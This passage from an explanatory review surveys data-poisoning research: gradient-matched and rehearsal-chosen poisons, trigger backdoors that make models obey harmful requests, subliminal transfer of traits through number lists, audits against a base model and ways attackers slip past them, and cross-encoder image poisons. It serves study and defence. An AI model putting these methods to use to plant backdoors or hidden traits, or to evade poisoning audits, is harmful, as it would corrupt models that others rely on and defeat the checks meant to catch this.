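Poison design mattered much more than model size, which had almost no effect. Repeating a fixed word or name five times in each poison instead of once raised the success rate from 26.0% to 57.7%.

Success also depended on training settings that an attacker can't learn from the base model. The success rate averaged 43.1% when victims used LoRA but only 4.7% when they fine-tuned every weight, the opposite of what Liang and colleagues found for backdoors in BERT. *PoisonForge* attributes the gap to LoRA concentrating the poisons' influence in fewer directions, but the full fine-tuning runs also used a learning rate ten times lower. In the later *Localize-and-Detect*, Sun, Nita-Rotaru and Oprea (2026) fully fine-tuned 72 models on similar poisons. The 16 models that reached a 60% success rate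 were all trained at the higher learning rate.

Some attacks work even when there is no checkpoint to study. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters from random weights. They included poisoned documents in which random tokens followed a trigger phrase, which taught the models to produce gibberish after that phrase. At every size, 250 poisoned documents were enough and 100 were too few, although the largest model trained on over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest.

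Souly and colleagues found the same pattern when they fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to obey harmful requests that contained a trigger. The attack's success depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples, even when they increased the clean data from 1,000 examples to 100,000. The attack also worked on GPT-3.5-turbo, a closed model that OpenAI let customers fine-tune.

### Matching gradients in text

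Weights are more useful to an attacker who wants to teach a model a behaviour that doesn't appear in the training data. *Winter Soldier* (Bouaziz, Usunier and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to do this, developed to let the owner of a dataset detect whether someone has trained a model on it. The owner chooses a prompt x and a response y, both made of random tokens, and never publishes them. Instead, the published data contains other texts that make a model trained on them more likely to answer x with y.

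To write these texts, Bouaziz and colleagues use gradient matching. They look for a poison text p that makes the following quantity as large as possible:

cos(gₛ, gₚ) = (gₛ · gₚ) / (‖gₛ‖ ‖gₚ‖)

Here gₛ is the gradient of the model's loss on y given x, and gₚ is the gradient of its loss on p. Both are gradients with respect to the model's weights. The cosine is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles.

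As in Wallace and colleagues' attack on RoBERTa, a training step on the poison p changes the loss on the secret by about −η gₛ · gₚ, where η is the learning rate. Take a model with two weights, a learning rate of 0.1 and gₛ = (3, 4). A poison with gradient (0.6, 0.8) has a cosine of 1 with gₛ, so training on it lowers the secret's loss by about 0.5. A poison with gradient (0.8, −0.6) has a cosine of 0 with gₛ, so training on it leaves that loss about the same.

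Words can't change gradually as pixels can, so Bouaziz and colleagues represent each position in the poison as probabilities over the vocabulary and feed the model a weighted mixture of tokens. They adjust the probabilities to raise the cosine, then draw real tokens from them.

The gradients came from one trained model, and the poisons were tested on another, trained from scratch from a different random start. In the main tests, the two models shared a tokenizer, architecture and training recipe, but had different weights. The poisons made up less than 0.005% of the training text. To detect the poisons, the owner counts how many of the secret tokens are among the model's top few guesses. For a model with 1.4 billion parameters and four secrets of five tokens each, the probability of such a good match by chance was about 10⁻⁵⁵.

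This number is overwhelming evidence that the model trained on the poisons, but it doesn't show that the model reliably gives the secret response, so it isn't comparable with the success rates of other attacks. The vocabulary has 49,136 tokens, so a given token has a chance of about 1 in 2,500 of being among 20 guesses. Even five matches out of 20 would have a probability of about 2 × 10⁻¹³ by chance.

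Putting the secret sequence itself into the data worked better than gradient matching. The latter hides the secret, but the poisons it produces are detectable because they are strings of unrelated words. An off-the-shelf text-quality classifier marked every one as low quality.

The attacker didn't need to match the victim's architecture. Against a victim with 135 million parameters, poisons made on a model of the same size gave the weakest evidence (a probability of 8 × 10⁻⁴), while poisons made on the 1.4-billion-parameter model gave the strongest (3 × 10⁻¹¹). A public checkpoint would save the attacker from having to train a model. If the victim fully fine-tuned that checkpoint, the attacker's gradients would also be correct for the first training step. Bouaziz and colleagues didn't test this case, so their results don't show how much shared weights would add.

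An attacker can also use gradients to pick poisons from existing text, which avoids the gibberish. In *What is in Your Safe Data?*, He, Xia and Henderson (2024) searched for harmless examples that weaken a chat model's refusals when someone fine-tunes the model on them. They ranked examples by how closely their gradients, or their features inside the model, resembled those of harmful examples. Fine-tuning on the top-ranked examples from Alpaca, a public set of instructions and responses, raised the share of harmful requests the model obeyed from under 20% to 66.5% when they ranked by gradients and to over 70% when they ranked by features. For comparison, *Follow the Gradient* (2026) reports 13% for 100 random examples. But features were less dependable than gradients. On a set of maths problems, the 100 examples ranked most harmful by features did less damage than the 100 ranked least harmful.

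The exact checkpoint may matter little for gradient-guided poisoning. Li, Chen and colleagues (2026) found in *High-quality Data Do not Mean Safe! Poisoning LLMs after Data Selection* that poisons made on one base model worked about as well on others.

### Choosing poisons by rehearsal

An attacker who rehearses can measure a poison's effect instead of predicting it from gradients. Fendley and colleagues point out that knowing the victim's training procedure makes such experiments possible. The experiments also need little compute, as one LoRA run in *PoisonForge* took about 30 minutes on a single graphics card.

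In *Pick Your Poison*, Muhamed, Diab and colleagues (2026) directly compared the two uses of a base model. They fine-tuned Llama-3-8B to do one of three things when a trigger appeared: refuse ordinary requests, print a destructive command or agree to harmful requests. The attacker could add only two to five poisons, chosen from 800 or 900 candidates. Their own method uses the results of trial runs to train a small model that predicts how well a set of poisons will work from its text. It then tries the sets predicted to work best and trains the small model on those results too. The table gives the attacks' success rates.

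| How the attacker chooses the poisons | Trial runs | Refusal | Command | Agreement | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| At random, average set | – | 4% | 39% | 28% | 24% |
| By the direction of their gradients | 10 | 25% | 32% | 12% | 23% |
| At random, best set in trials | 1,500 | 39% | 76% | 52% | 56% |
| By the best gradient-based ranking, then trials | 1,500 | 58% | 68% | 41% | 56% |
| By predictions learned from trials | 1,500 | 72% | 92% | 67% | 77% |

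The winning method used no gradients. Scoring each poison by the direction of its gradient was no better on average than choosing at random. With 1,500 trial runs, the best gradient-based ranking only matched the best of 1,500 random sets.

Gradient rankings score each poison separately, but poisons affect one another during training. For the refusal attack, Muhamed and colleagues built a set by repeatedly adding whichever example helped most. The attack succeeded 0% of the time with two poisons, 33% with three and 76% with four. With four copies of the best single poison, it succeeded 0% of the time.

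These trial runs used the victim's clean data and training settings, which a real attacker would have to guess, though guesses may be good enough in some cases. Predictions learned from short runs on small datasets also helped to choose poisons for longer runs on larger datasets. The chosen sets succeeded 58% to 80% of the time, compared with 20% to 34% for random sets, but the attacker still had about ten trial runs of the victim's full procedure. In another test, Muhamed and colleagues doubled the clean data without changing the poisons. The success rate fell to 0% when each training step used all the data, but reached 71% in some runs that used small batches, which are more common.

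The advantage was much less dependable when the attacker rehearsed on a different base model from the victim's. Muhamed and colleagues tested sets chosen on Llama-3-8B on nine other models. The chosen sets beat the best of ten random sets on six of the nine models for two of the three behaviours, and on only four for the third.

An attacker can test poisons on the victim's base model without downloading it. Muhamed and colleagues also attacked Kimi-K2.5, a trillion-parameter model, through Thinking Machines' Tinker service, without access to its weights or gradients. After 200 trial runs, a chosen pair of poisons succeeded 72% of the time, compared with an average of 16% for random pairs.

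### Fewer, less visible or more reliable poisons

Leaving aside traits that text can carry over from the model that wrote it, knowing the checkpoint might let an attacker use fewer poisons. In the refusal attack, four well-chosen poisons did far better than four random ones. But Muhamed and colleagues deliberately used the smallest numbers of poisons at which the attacks had some success, and they didn't report how many random poisons would do as well as the chosen ones. If ten or twenty would, a seller who can submit that many examples gains little from knowing the checkpoint.

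The checkpoint could also help an attacker choose poisons that are harder to notice. Someone who reads the seller's examples may see the same brand name in all of them, whereas the examples that He and colleagues selected contain nothing harmful. But their victim models trained only on those examples, so the result doesn't show what effect a few of them would have in a large clean dataset. The effect was also a general weakening of refusals, and it may be much harder to choose innocent-looking examples that teach a model to mention one particular brand.

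The most plausible benefit to the attacker is greater certainty that the attack will work. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) reran several published attacks in *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* and found that success depended heavily on the model. For example, a backdoor that reportedly spreads almost perfectly between languages in larger models failed completely in models with 1 to 4 billion parameters. An attacker who tested the attack on the right model could discover this kind of failure before submitting any poisoned data.

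An attacker can replace some of this rehearsal with a forecast. *PoisonForge* includes a classifier that predicts from an attack's design whether its success will be low, medium or high. Given the lengths of the task's inputs and outputs, among other things, it was right 75% and 83% of the time on two tasks that it hadn't trained on. Attacks on the second task succeeded only 12% of the time on average, so always guessing "low" would probably do well there too.

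None of these studies measures how much the checkpoint helps the attacker separately from the attacker's other knowledge. A researcher could measure this by rehearsing the same attack on the victim's exact base model, on another model from its family and on an unrelated model, each time using clean data and settings that the attacker had to guess. For comparison, another group of attackers would submit the same number of poisons without rehearsing.

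### Auditing a fine-tuned model against its base

The firm can use the base model too. *Follow the Gradient* describes several methods that rank fine-tuning documents by how likely they are to make a model less safe, so the firm can remove the worst ones before training. After training, it can compare the finished model with the base, but ordinary fine-tuning also changes a model, and those changes are hard to tell apart from the effects of poison.

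Sun and colleagues designed an audit for attacks like those in *PoisonForge*, where the task itself brings out the planted content and there is no trigger to look for. It has two stages:

1. **Find the tasks that changed most.** The auditor gives both models the same text and measures how much their predictions of the next token differ. The auditor does this for 141 tasks and keeps the three with the largest average difference.
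2. **Look for new content that keeps recurring.** For each of these tasks, the auditor collects 90 responses from each model and looks for words or phrases that the base model never used. If one of them appears in at least 60% of the fine-tuned model's responses, the audit reports poisoning.

The test covered 108 poisoned versions of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, 53 of which produced the planted content at least 60% of the time. The audit named the right task for 45 of these 53 and for 11 of the 55 weaker attacks, and it wrongly flagged one of 30 clean models. Without the comparison to the base model, the second stage flagged at least one task on 28 of the 30 clean models, because some phrases recur in a task's responses for reasons unrelated to poisoning.

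The auditor needs the base model's outputs but not its weights. The first stage included the poisoned task in its top three for 73 of the 108 models. When Sun and colleagues compared the two models' internal states instead, it did so for only 25 or 29, depending on which layer outputs they used.

The audit works less well when ordinary training has changed more of the tasks on the list. In one test, it identified the right task for eight of 12 poisoned models when the clean data covered 20 tasks, but for at most two when the data covered 40 or 100. Keeping ten tasks after the first stage instead of three brought the result back to eight, but required about three times as much response generation. The list also has to include the task the attacker chose. When Sun and colleagues removed it, the audit classified 100 of the 108 poisoned models as clean.

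An attacker with the same base model can look for content that the audit will miss. Two successful attacks that planted the word "Birds" in poems escaped the audit because the base model already used the word there. An attacker can also vary the planted content so that no single phrase recurs often enough to be caught. One attack that rotated among five names for the same thing evaded the audit while succeeding over 60% of the time. Sun and colleagues then tried 12 other attacks that varied the wording. All were less effective than the originals, and the audit caught the two that still reached a 60% success rate.

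## Do poisons written by a model work only on its own relatives?

An attacker can have a language model write the poisons. Text carries statistical traces of the model that produced it, and training on that text can change another model in ways that someone reading the text wouldn't expect. *Subliminal Learning* (Cloud, Le and colleagues, 2025) named this effect, in which a model trained on another model's outputs acquires one of that model's traits, although the outputs don't mention it. Researchers can use the effect to measure directly how much a shared checkpoint helps the attacker. They can train two victims on the same text, one that starts from the attacker's checkpoint and one that doesn't, and compare them.

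### Owls in lists of numbers

The best-known experiment has five steps.

1. The researchers take a language model and add a system prompt (standing instructions that precede the user's request) telling it that it loves owls. They call this model the teacher.
2. They ask the teacher to continue short lists of numbers, such as 192, 437, 362, with up to ten more.
3. They discard every answer that contains anything except numbers in the requested format.
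4. They fine-tune a fresh copy of the original model, the student, on the remaining requests and answers. The student never gets the system prompt about owls.
5. They ask the student to name its favourite animal, in many different wordings.

The students named owls far more often than the original model did, and more often than students trained on numbers from a model without the system prompt. Results were similar for other animals and for trees, and when teachers wrote code or step-by-step reasoning instead of numbers. Harmful tendencies passed to students in the same way. *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models* (2026) confirmed the animal result on Qwen2.5-7B, with some differences in the size of the effect. Cloud and colleagues could not find the trait by reading the data, and the language models they asked to look for it could not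 reliably detect it.

Students with a different base model mostly did not pick up the preference. Numbers from OpenAI's GPT-4.1 nano changed another copy of GPT-4.1 nano but not Qwen2.5. Transfer also failed between most pairs of different GPT models. The exception was GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o, which Cloud and colleagues think OpenAI trained from the same checkpoint. Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026) did find weak transfer between different base models in *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*.

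### Why shared starting weights help

Cloud and colleagues also proved that if teacher and student start from the same weights, one sufficiently small training step on any of the teacher's outputs moves the student towards the teacher, whatever the inputs were.

Zhang and Chen (2026), in *Quantum Subliminal Learning*, reduce the core of the proof to one formula. Let θ₀ be the shared starting weights and θ₀ + Δ the teacher's weights after it has acquired the trait. J lists how fast the outputs change as each weight changes. The teacher's outputs then differ from the student's by about JΔ, and a training step that shrinks this difference changes the student's weights by about

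η JᵀJΔ,

where η is the learning rate. The overlap between this step and the teacher's own change is Δ · (η JᵀJΔ) = η‖JΔ‖². A squared length can't be negative, so to first order the step can't lead away from the teacher. The overlap is zero only if the teacher's change had no effect on the outputs in question.

Suppose a model has two weights, w₁ and w₂. Its liking for owls depends only on w₁, and the number it writes is w₁ + w₂. Fine-tuning the teacher to like owls raises w₁ by 2, so its number also rises by 2. If a student from the same checkpoint trains on this number with a learning rate of 0.1, both of its weights rise by 0.2. It likes owls slightly more, although it trained only on a number. A student from a different checkpoint might write w₂ − w₁ instead, with its number also starting 2 below the teacher's. The same training raises its w₂ by 0.2 but lowers its w₁ by 0.2, so it likes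 owls less.

In the first student, the same link between owls and numbers acts twice. It turns the teacher's liking for owls into a change in numbers, then turns the student's training on those numbers back into a liking for owls. The combined effect depends on the link multiplied by itself, which is never negative. *Why Ghost Outputs Teach* (Li, Ying and colleagues, 2026) derives the general version, in which the link is a kernel like the one that governs how training on a poison moves a target's features. In two unrelated networks the links differ, and their product can have either sign.

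The theorem covers only one small training step, but real training takes many. Kitkana and Arora (2026), in *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting*, tracked training from start to finish in a small network with ten outputs for handwritten digits and three spare outputs. A teacher network learned to classify digits. A student started from the same random weights as the teacher and trained only to match the teacher's three spare outputs on images of random noise. The student still classified 55% of real digits correctly on average, compared with about 10% for guessing.

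The student's training gradient pointed slightly towards better digit classification in 78% of the steps, but the average cosine between the two directions was only 0.0075. When Kitkana and Arora removed this component from each step, accuracy fell to 10%, while the student matched the spare outputs as well as before. The weak but persistent alignment was therefore enough to teach the task. Zhang and Chen found that if the teacher moves too far from the shared starting point, the formula becomes inaccurate and the student learns less.

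The theorem also doesn't specify the size of the effect, so an attacker who has the right checkpoint can still fail. Feng and colleagues trained students on the same 25,800 number lists, written by a teacher that preferred cats and shared the students' base model. The student named cats 87% of the time when trained with the most restricted form of LoRA, but only 3% of the time with full fine-tuning. Full fine-tuning did transfer the preference strongly when there were 500,000 lists.

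### Varying one shared property at a time

Two copies of a checkpoint have everything in common, so the failures between GPT-4.1 nano and Qwen don't show which shared property matters. In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) separated the properties using Pythia and OLMo, two open model families that include versions pretrained in deliberately different ways. Some versions share their initial random weights but not the order of their pretraining data, and others share the order but not the weights. Tang and colleagues had to retrain some of the Pythia models after discovering that versions published as having different initial weights had the same ones.

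These "initial weights" are the random numbers from which pretraining begins, whereas the theorem's starting weights are the checkpoint from which fine-tuning begins. Only the "same model" rows in the table below meet the theorem's condition.

The teachers were fine-tuned models with a strong preference for one animal, and the students trained on their filtered number lists. Tang and colleagues measured how likely each student was to name the animal, and compared this with control students trained on numbers from a model without the preference. They repeated this with many training settings and counted the runs in which the student was more likely to name the animal than every control.

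| Teacher and student | Runs that beat every control | Median rise among those runs (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia: same model | 97% | 35.3 |
| Pythia: same initial weights, different data order | 47% | 6.0 |
| Pythia: different initial weights, same data order | 16% | 1.9 |
| Pythia: both different | 19% | 0.8 |
| OLMo: same model | 86% | 9.6 |
| OLMo: same initial weights, different pretraining data | 37% | 2.1 |
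| OLMo: different initial weights, same pretraining data | 48% | 3.4 |
| OLMo: both different | 37% | 2.5 |
| Pythia models of different sizes | 18% | 1.9 |
| One Pythia model, one OLMo model | 14% | 2.5 |

The medians include only runs that beat every control. This excludes 3% of runs with identical Pythia models, but 81% of runs with Pythia models that differ in both respects. The 0.8 points are therefore the typical rise among the most successful fifth of those runs, and a typical run probably rose by less. Comparing 35.3 with 0.8 probably understates how much the shared checkpoint helped.

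Even so, the weak transfer is real. In the "both different" row, 5,010 of the Pythia runs beat every control. If the teacher's preference had made no difference, more than 586 would rarely have done so by chance. Subliminal learning therefore doesn't require a shared checkpoint, but sharing one made the effect more than 40 times as large in Pythia, going by the medians, and nearly four times as large in OLMo.

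Sharing only part of a model's history recovered little of the same-model effect. In Pythia, shared initial weights helped more than a shared data order, while in OLMo, shared pretraining data helped more than shared initial weights. An attacker who knows how the victim's model was made but doesn't have the model would still fall far short of the same-model result.

A close relative can occasionally be a better source of poisons than the victim's own checkpoint. Tang and colleagues used Pythia checkpoints from different points in pretraining, each as both teacher and student. Numbers generated by one fairly early checkpoint changed later checkpoints more than they changed the early one. Pythia had developed the ability to pass on a preference before the ability to pick one up.

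The models in this study are small (160 million to 1 billion parameters in most of the number-list tests) and were not trained as chat assistants. The strongest results between different Pythia models often came after long training that also damaged the student's general language ability. A victim would probably notice that damage. OLMo showed almost none.

A shared checkpoint no longer gave a consistent advantage in a second set of tests, in which the student wrote ordinary text and the teacher supplied its probabilities for every next word. A preference for bears passed between different models in 26 of 30 pairs. Companies do train models this way, but a poisoner who can only add examples to a training set can't supply probabilities, so the tests with number lists are closer to a poisoning attack.

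### What the numbers carry

A system prompt changes no weights, so the theorem doesn't strictly cover the original owl experiment. Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) address this case in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*. They found that a prompt such as "You love cats" acts much like a fixed vector added to the model's activations, the numbers that pass between its layers. Adding the vector without the prompt also produced number lists that transmitted the preference. Training on such lists shifted the student's activations in nearly the same direction.

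That direction makes the model more likely to talk about cats and slightly changes which numbers it writes. The effect on numbers is an accident of how a particular network stores information. The student learns the direction because it helps predict the numbers, and it picks up the preference for cats as a result. In another network, the direction that stands for cats affects numbers differently, so learning to predict the same lists doesn't necessarily produce that preference. Blank and colleagues checked this with Qwen and OLMo. Each model's own directions helped it predict its own numbers, but OLMo's directions made OLMo worse at predicting Qwen's numbers.

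In *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation*, Hadley and Gultepe (2026) tested whether arbitrary features of the weights carry the signal. They added random noise to a model's weights and used the noisy copy as both teacher and student. If the teacher's numbers reflected real associations, such as a cat's nine lives, the noise should have weakened the transfer. Instead, the effect became 1.9 times as large in Gemma and 1.3 times as large in Llama. They disagree with Blank and colleagues on one point, because their students of prompted teachers didn't behave as if a fixed vector had been added.

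This kind of signal is easy to disrupt. In *Towards Understanding Subliminal Learning*, Schrodi, Kempf and colleagues (2026) traced it to the 5% to 18% of positions at which teachers with different preferences would have continued a list differently. Students trained only on those positions still acquired the preference, while those trained on all the other positions acquired little or none of it. Paraphrasing the requests mostly suppressed the effect, even when the same teacher answered them. So did mixing number lists from a Qwen teacher and a Gemma teacher that had the same preference.

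In Pythia, transfer seems to depend partly on how often each number appears in the teacher's lists. Tang and colleagues replaced these lists with numbers drawn at random at the same frequencies. Between identical models, the new lists produced 40% to 92% of the original transfer in Pythia, but only 5% to 36% in OLMo. In earlier tests on larger chat models, shuffling the numbers removed most of the effect, so the ratios from Pythia may not hold for the models that companies fine-tune.

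### Why prose can cross between families

Prose can carry a preference to much more distantly related models than number lists can. In *Phantom Transfer*, Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) transmitted preferences for a country, a religion or a politician between model families, for example from Google's Gemma to GPT-4.1. They used ordinary answers that had passed strict filters meant to remove any mention of the subject.

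An attacker doesn't even have to write the text. Aden-Ali, Golowich and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Effects in Your Data*, selected it from existing preference data, in which each request p comes with a better answer r⁺ and a worse one r⁻. They gave each example a score,

[log Pr(r⁺ | s, p) − log Pr(r⁻ | s, p)] − [log Pr(r⁺ | p) − log Pr(r⁻ | p)],

where s is a system prompt that describes the behaviour they want. The score measures how much the prompt strengthens the model's preference for the better answer. If the gap between the two log-probabilities is 3 with the owl prompt and 2 without it, the example scores 1. They kept the highest-scoring examples and trained a student on them without the prompt.

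Student models trained on such selections began to favour a chosen animal, answer in Spanish even though the examples contained no Spanish, or adopt the persona of an evil ruler. The effects also appeared in other model families. Aden-Ali and colleagues expect the method to work less well on plain requests and responses, which tend to be less varied than preference data. The marketplace firm's product descriptions are plain request-and-response data.

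This happens because many weak correlations add up. Suppose each example pushes the model by 0.02 towards owls and by 1 in a random direction. Over 40,000 examples, the pushes towards owls add up to 800, while the random ones largely cancel, leaving about 200. Each example's link with owls is too faint to look suspicious.

Whether the sum has the same effect on a different model depends on where the correlations come from. Syla and Li (2026), in *Subliminal Effects in Your Data*, their notes on a lecture by one of the paper's authors, state the necessary assumption that different models represent requests and answers in roughly the same way. This is plausible for prose. A model that favours Britain might suggest tea a little more often, and any model trained on enough English will have learned the same association. Models have no such common source for a link between 437 and owls. Feng and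 colleagues report that follow-up work found faint traces of the preference in Draganov and colleagues' texts, which people and language models could often identify.

An attacker who writes poisons in prose doesn't need the victim's checkpoint to use associations that all models share, but a defender can look for those associations with any capable model. Traces that affect only one model's relatives are harder for an outsider to see, but the attacker has to guess the right checkpoint to use them.

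The firm has the right checkpoint and can use it to look for both kinds. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (Hu, Koyejo and Potts, 2026) describes a search for the system prompt that would have made the base model most likely to write the training data. On number lists from Qwen teachers with a favourite animal, the recovered prompts named the animal in 18 of 20 attempts. The method also identified the prompts behind selections like those of Aden-Ali and colleagues.

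### From favourite animals to useful poisons

A liking for owls is harmless, and simple traits may be the easiest to transmit. In *Beyond Owls*, Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026) tried to transmit more complex ones between copies of the same Qwen model. They trained a teacher to count letters, then had it answer unrelated requests. A student trained on those answers improved from 27.3% to 59.8% at counting letters. Another student learned a backdoor from number lists alone. It replied in French to 23.5% of prompts with a woman's name and to none with a man's. A third tried to cheat in 58.3% of chess games, up from 10.9% before training.

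The French and chess students trained on the teacher's probabilities for its 32 most likely next tokens, which a poisoner can't supply. Only the letter-counting student and a second version of the backdoor, which took 4.5 million number lists, learned from text alone. In every case, the teacher wrote the student's entire training set. The seller who wants the firm's model to recommend a brand can contribute only a small part of the firm's training data, and ten examples that openly name the brand might well achieve more than thousands that don't.

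The seller wouldn't need the model's weights to write either kind. OpenAI has never published the weights of GPT-4.1 nano, yet Cloud and colleagues could give it a preference with a prompt, collect the numbers it generated and fine-tune another copy on them. Query access is enough to produce the text, and a fine-tuning service is enough to test it. Keeping weights secret therefore protects a victim less if outsiders can use the same model through a service.

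## Does a varied choice of backbones restore the attacker's uncertainty?

Poisons that the seller prepares on one version of CLIP may fail if the marketplace firm uses a different encoder. If firms chose from a wide range of encoders, the seller would often guess wrong. How much this protects the firms depends on how poorly poisons work on the wrong encoder and on whether the seller can make poisons that work on several encoders at once.

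### Success on the wrong encoder

Schwarzschild, Goldblum and colleagues (*Just How Toxic is Data Poisoning?*, 2021) gave each attack the weights of one encoder, then tested the poisons on victims that used either that encoder or one of two others. Every victim froze its encoder and trained a linear head. The attacker could change each pixel by at most 8 on a scale of 0 to 255. On CIFAR-10, the victim had 2,500 training images, of which 25 were poisons. On TinyImageNet, the attacker used 250 poisons. Aghakhani and colleagues later tested the same CIFAR-10 poisons on more encoders, including one with the attacker's architecture but different weights.

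| Attack | CIFAR-10, attacker's ResNet-18 | CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 with other weights | CIFAR-10, two other architectures | TinyImageNet, attacker's VGG16 | TinyImageNet, two other architectures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature collision | 22% | 6% | 7% | 49% | 2% |
| Convex polytope | 33% | 7% | 7% | 14% | 1% |
| Bullseye polytope | 85% | 10% | 8.5% | 100% | 10.5% |

The bullseye attack loses about nine-tenths of its success on the wrong encoder. Some of the remaining successes may be ordinary classification errors. Heads trained on 2,500 CIFAR-10 images classified 75% to 80% of test pictures correctly, so they would put a random picture in one particular wrong class 2% to 3% of the time without any poison.

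An attacker with the wrong encoder still usually fails when the pixel limit is looser. Schwarzschild and colleagues also recreated Zhu and colleagues' original set-up, with five poisons among 500 images and a pixel limit about three times as large. The polytope attack succeeded 88% of the time on the attacker's own ResNet-18 and 16% on a MobileNetV2.

### Preparing poisons on several encoders

The attacker's answer is to optimise the poisons on many surrogates together. Suppose the attacker has encoders φ₁, …, φₘ and wants n poisons p₁, …, pₙ for a target t. Zhu and colleagues extended feature collision by adding up the distances over every encoder and every poison:

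Σᵢ Σⱼ ‖φᵢ(pⱼ) − φᵢ(t)‖² / ‖φᵢ(t)‖²

The division keeps an encoder with large or numerous features from dominating the sum. But each poison now has to match the target's features in every encoder at once, and the search often does this by adding a visible image of the target to the poison. In one of Zhu and colleagues' examples, a fish could be seen in pictures of hooks. The firm's staff might well notice a faint knife in a photo of a saucepan.

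The polytope attack asks for less, because the poisons only have to surround the target. Its objective is

½ Σᵢ ‖φᵢ(t) − Σⱼ cᵢⱼ φᵢ(pⱼ)‖² / ‖φᵢ(t)‖²,

where the weights cᵢⱼ are non-negative and add up to 1 for each encoder. They can differ from one encoder to the next, so the target may sit in a different part of the polytope in each.

Zhu and colleagues tested both attacks with 18 surrogates, three from each of six architectures. They also switched on dropout, which turns off a random selection of a network's units at each step, so each surrogate acted as many slightly different networks without using more memory. The eight victim encoders had weights the attacker had never seen. Six had an architecture from the surrogate set, and the other two, a ResNet18 and a DenseNet121, did not. Each victim trained only a head, on the same task as in the full fine-tuning tests, with five poisoned ships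 and a frog as the target. Pixels could change by up to about 25 on the 0-to-255 scale. Feature collision did not exceed a 50% success rate on any victim, while the polytope attack came close to or exceeded 50% on most of them.

*Bullseye Polytope* gives each of the n poisons the same weight, 1/n, in every encoder. Only the poisons' average has to match the target, whereas feature collision tries to match each poison to it. If two poisons have feature values of 3 and 5 and the target has 4, the average is exact although neither poison matches. A target in the middle of the polytope is also less likely to fall outside it when an unfamiliar encoder shifts the features. Aghakhani and colleagues tested this with nine sets of uneven fixed weights, and the more even sets generally did better, especially on unfamiliar architectures.

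The bullseye attack succeeded modestly more often than the original polytope attack with Zhu and colleagues' surrogates and victims. After 800 optimisation steps, it succeeded 42.5% of the time with five poisons, compared with 37.25% for the polytope attack, and 57.75% of the time with ten, compared with 51.25%. The gain in speed was much larger, with a full run of 4,000 steps taking 47 minutes instead of 1,002. Tightening the pixel limit to about 8 lowered the bullseye attack's success rate with five poisons only to 33%.

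When the victims fine-tuned every weight, a version that averaged each surrogate's features over three random dropout patterns beat the original attack by 26.75 percentage points on average. Aghakhani and colleagues also used averaging to handle uncertainty about the target. They replaced the target's features with the average features of five photos of the same car from different angles. With a frozen encoder, this raised success on unseen angles by more than 16 points, to almost 50%. The seller could use this if the knife photo might change before upload.

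These tests don't show what the seller gives up by preparing for many encoders instead of one. Schwarzschild and colleagues measured this on CIFAR-10, keeping the training set at 2,500 images and the limit on pixel changes at 8.

| Attack | Poisons | One surrogate: on its own encoder | One surrogate: on other encoders | Several surrogates: on the known encoder | Several surrogates: on other encoders |
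|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature collision | 50 | 23% | 7% | 17% | 19.5% |
| Feature collision | 100 | 59% | 5% | 40% | 33% |
| Feature collision | 250 | 93% | 17% | 79% | 69% |
| Convex polytope | 50 | 24% | 8% | 22% | 22% |
| Convex polytope | 100 | 38% | 2.5% | 33% | 28% |
| Convex polytope | 250 | 49% | 5% | 47% | 37% |

With 250 poisons, preparing feature collisions on several surrogates lowered the attack's success rate by 14 points on the known encoder and raised it by 52 on the others. But 250 poisons are a tenth of the training set and as many pictures as a whole class contains, which is probably more than the seller could plant. With 50 poisons, the attack failed about four times in five whichever encoder the victim used. Schwarzschild and colleagues don't list the surrogates' architectures for this test, so some of the "other" encoders may have shared a design with a surrogate.

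### Attacks that lose less on an unfamiliar model

Some poisons transfer much better than these. In *First-Order Efficient General-Purpose Clean-Label Data Poisoning*, Zheng and Li attacked victim networks trained from random weights, so the attacker did not know their starting weights. The method finds a small change to a surrogate's weights that would make it misclassify the target, then adjusts the poisons so that training on them pushes the weights toward that change. Zheng and Li used eight surrogates of a single architecture and 500 poisons among 50,000 CIFAR-10 images. The attack succeeded 97% to 100% of the time on new networks of the same architecture and 73% to 93% of the time on two other architectures. These figures come from only three targets, all birds, and each poison contained a faint copy of the target.

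Results for image generators are similar. *Nightshade* (2023) describes poisons that make a model draw, say, a cat when the user asks for a dog. With 200 poisons, the attack succeeded 87% to 96% of the time when the attacker and the victim used the same model, and 72% to 90% when they used different ones. Poisons made on Stable Diffusion XL succeeded at least 85% of the time on all four models tested. An attacker who used that model would gain almost nothing from knowing which of the four the victim had chosen.

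Neither attack cleanly tests a frozen encoder with a new head, where the knife photo has to land on the wrong side of one boundary. But they do show that a poisoning attack's success doesn't always drop steeply on unfamiliar models.

### What a mix of backbones does to the odds

Suppose that an attack succeeds 90% of the time on the right backbone and 10% of the time on a wrong one. These numbers are invented, but they are close to the bullseye attack's results. If half of all victims use one backbone and the attacker prepares poisons on it, the average success rate is

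0.5 × 90% + 0.5 × 10% = 50%.

If five backbones are equally common, it falls to

0.2 × 90% + 0.8 × 10% = 26%.

Variety has roughly halved the attacker's success. Now suppose the attacker makes poisons for all five backbones together, and these succeed 60% of the time on each. The attacker's average success rate is then 60% however the victims are distributed, so variety no longer helps, and the attacker does better than when half the victims used the same backbone. Preparing for all five is the better choice unless more than 62.5% of the victims use the same backbone.

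The feature-collision results with 250 poisons follow this pattern. If a fifth of victims used the attacker's encoder and the rest used encoders like the other two, the average success rate would be 32% for poisons made on one surrogate and 71% for poisons made on several.

A cruder option for an attacker who can plant more pictures is to make a separate set of poisons for each backbone. The seller could post five pictures for each of five encoders. If the sets didn't interfere, each would work about as well as it would alone. But the seller would need five times as many pictures, which would give the firm's staff five times as many chances to notice something.

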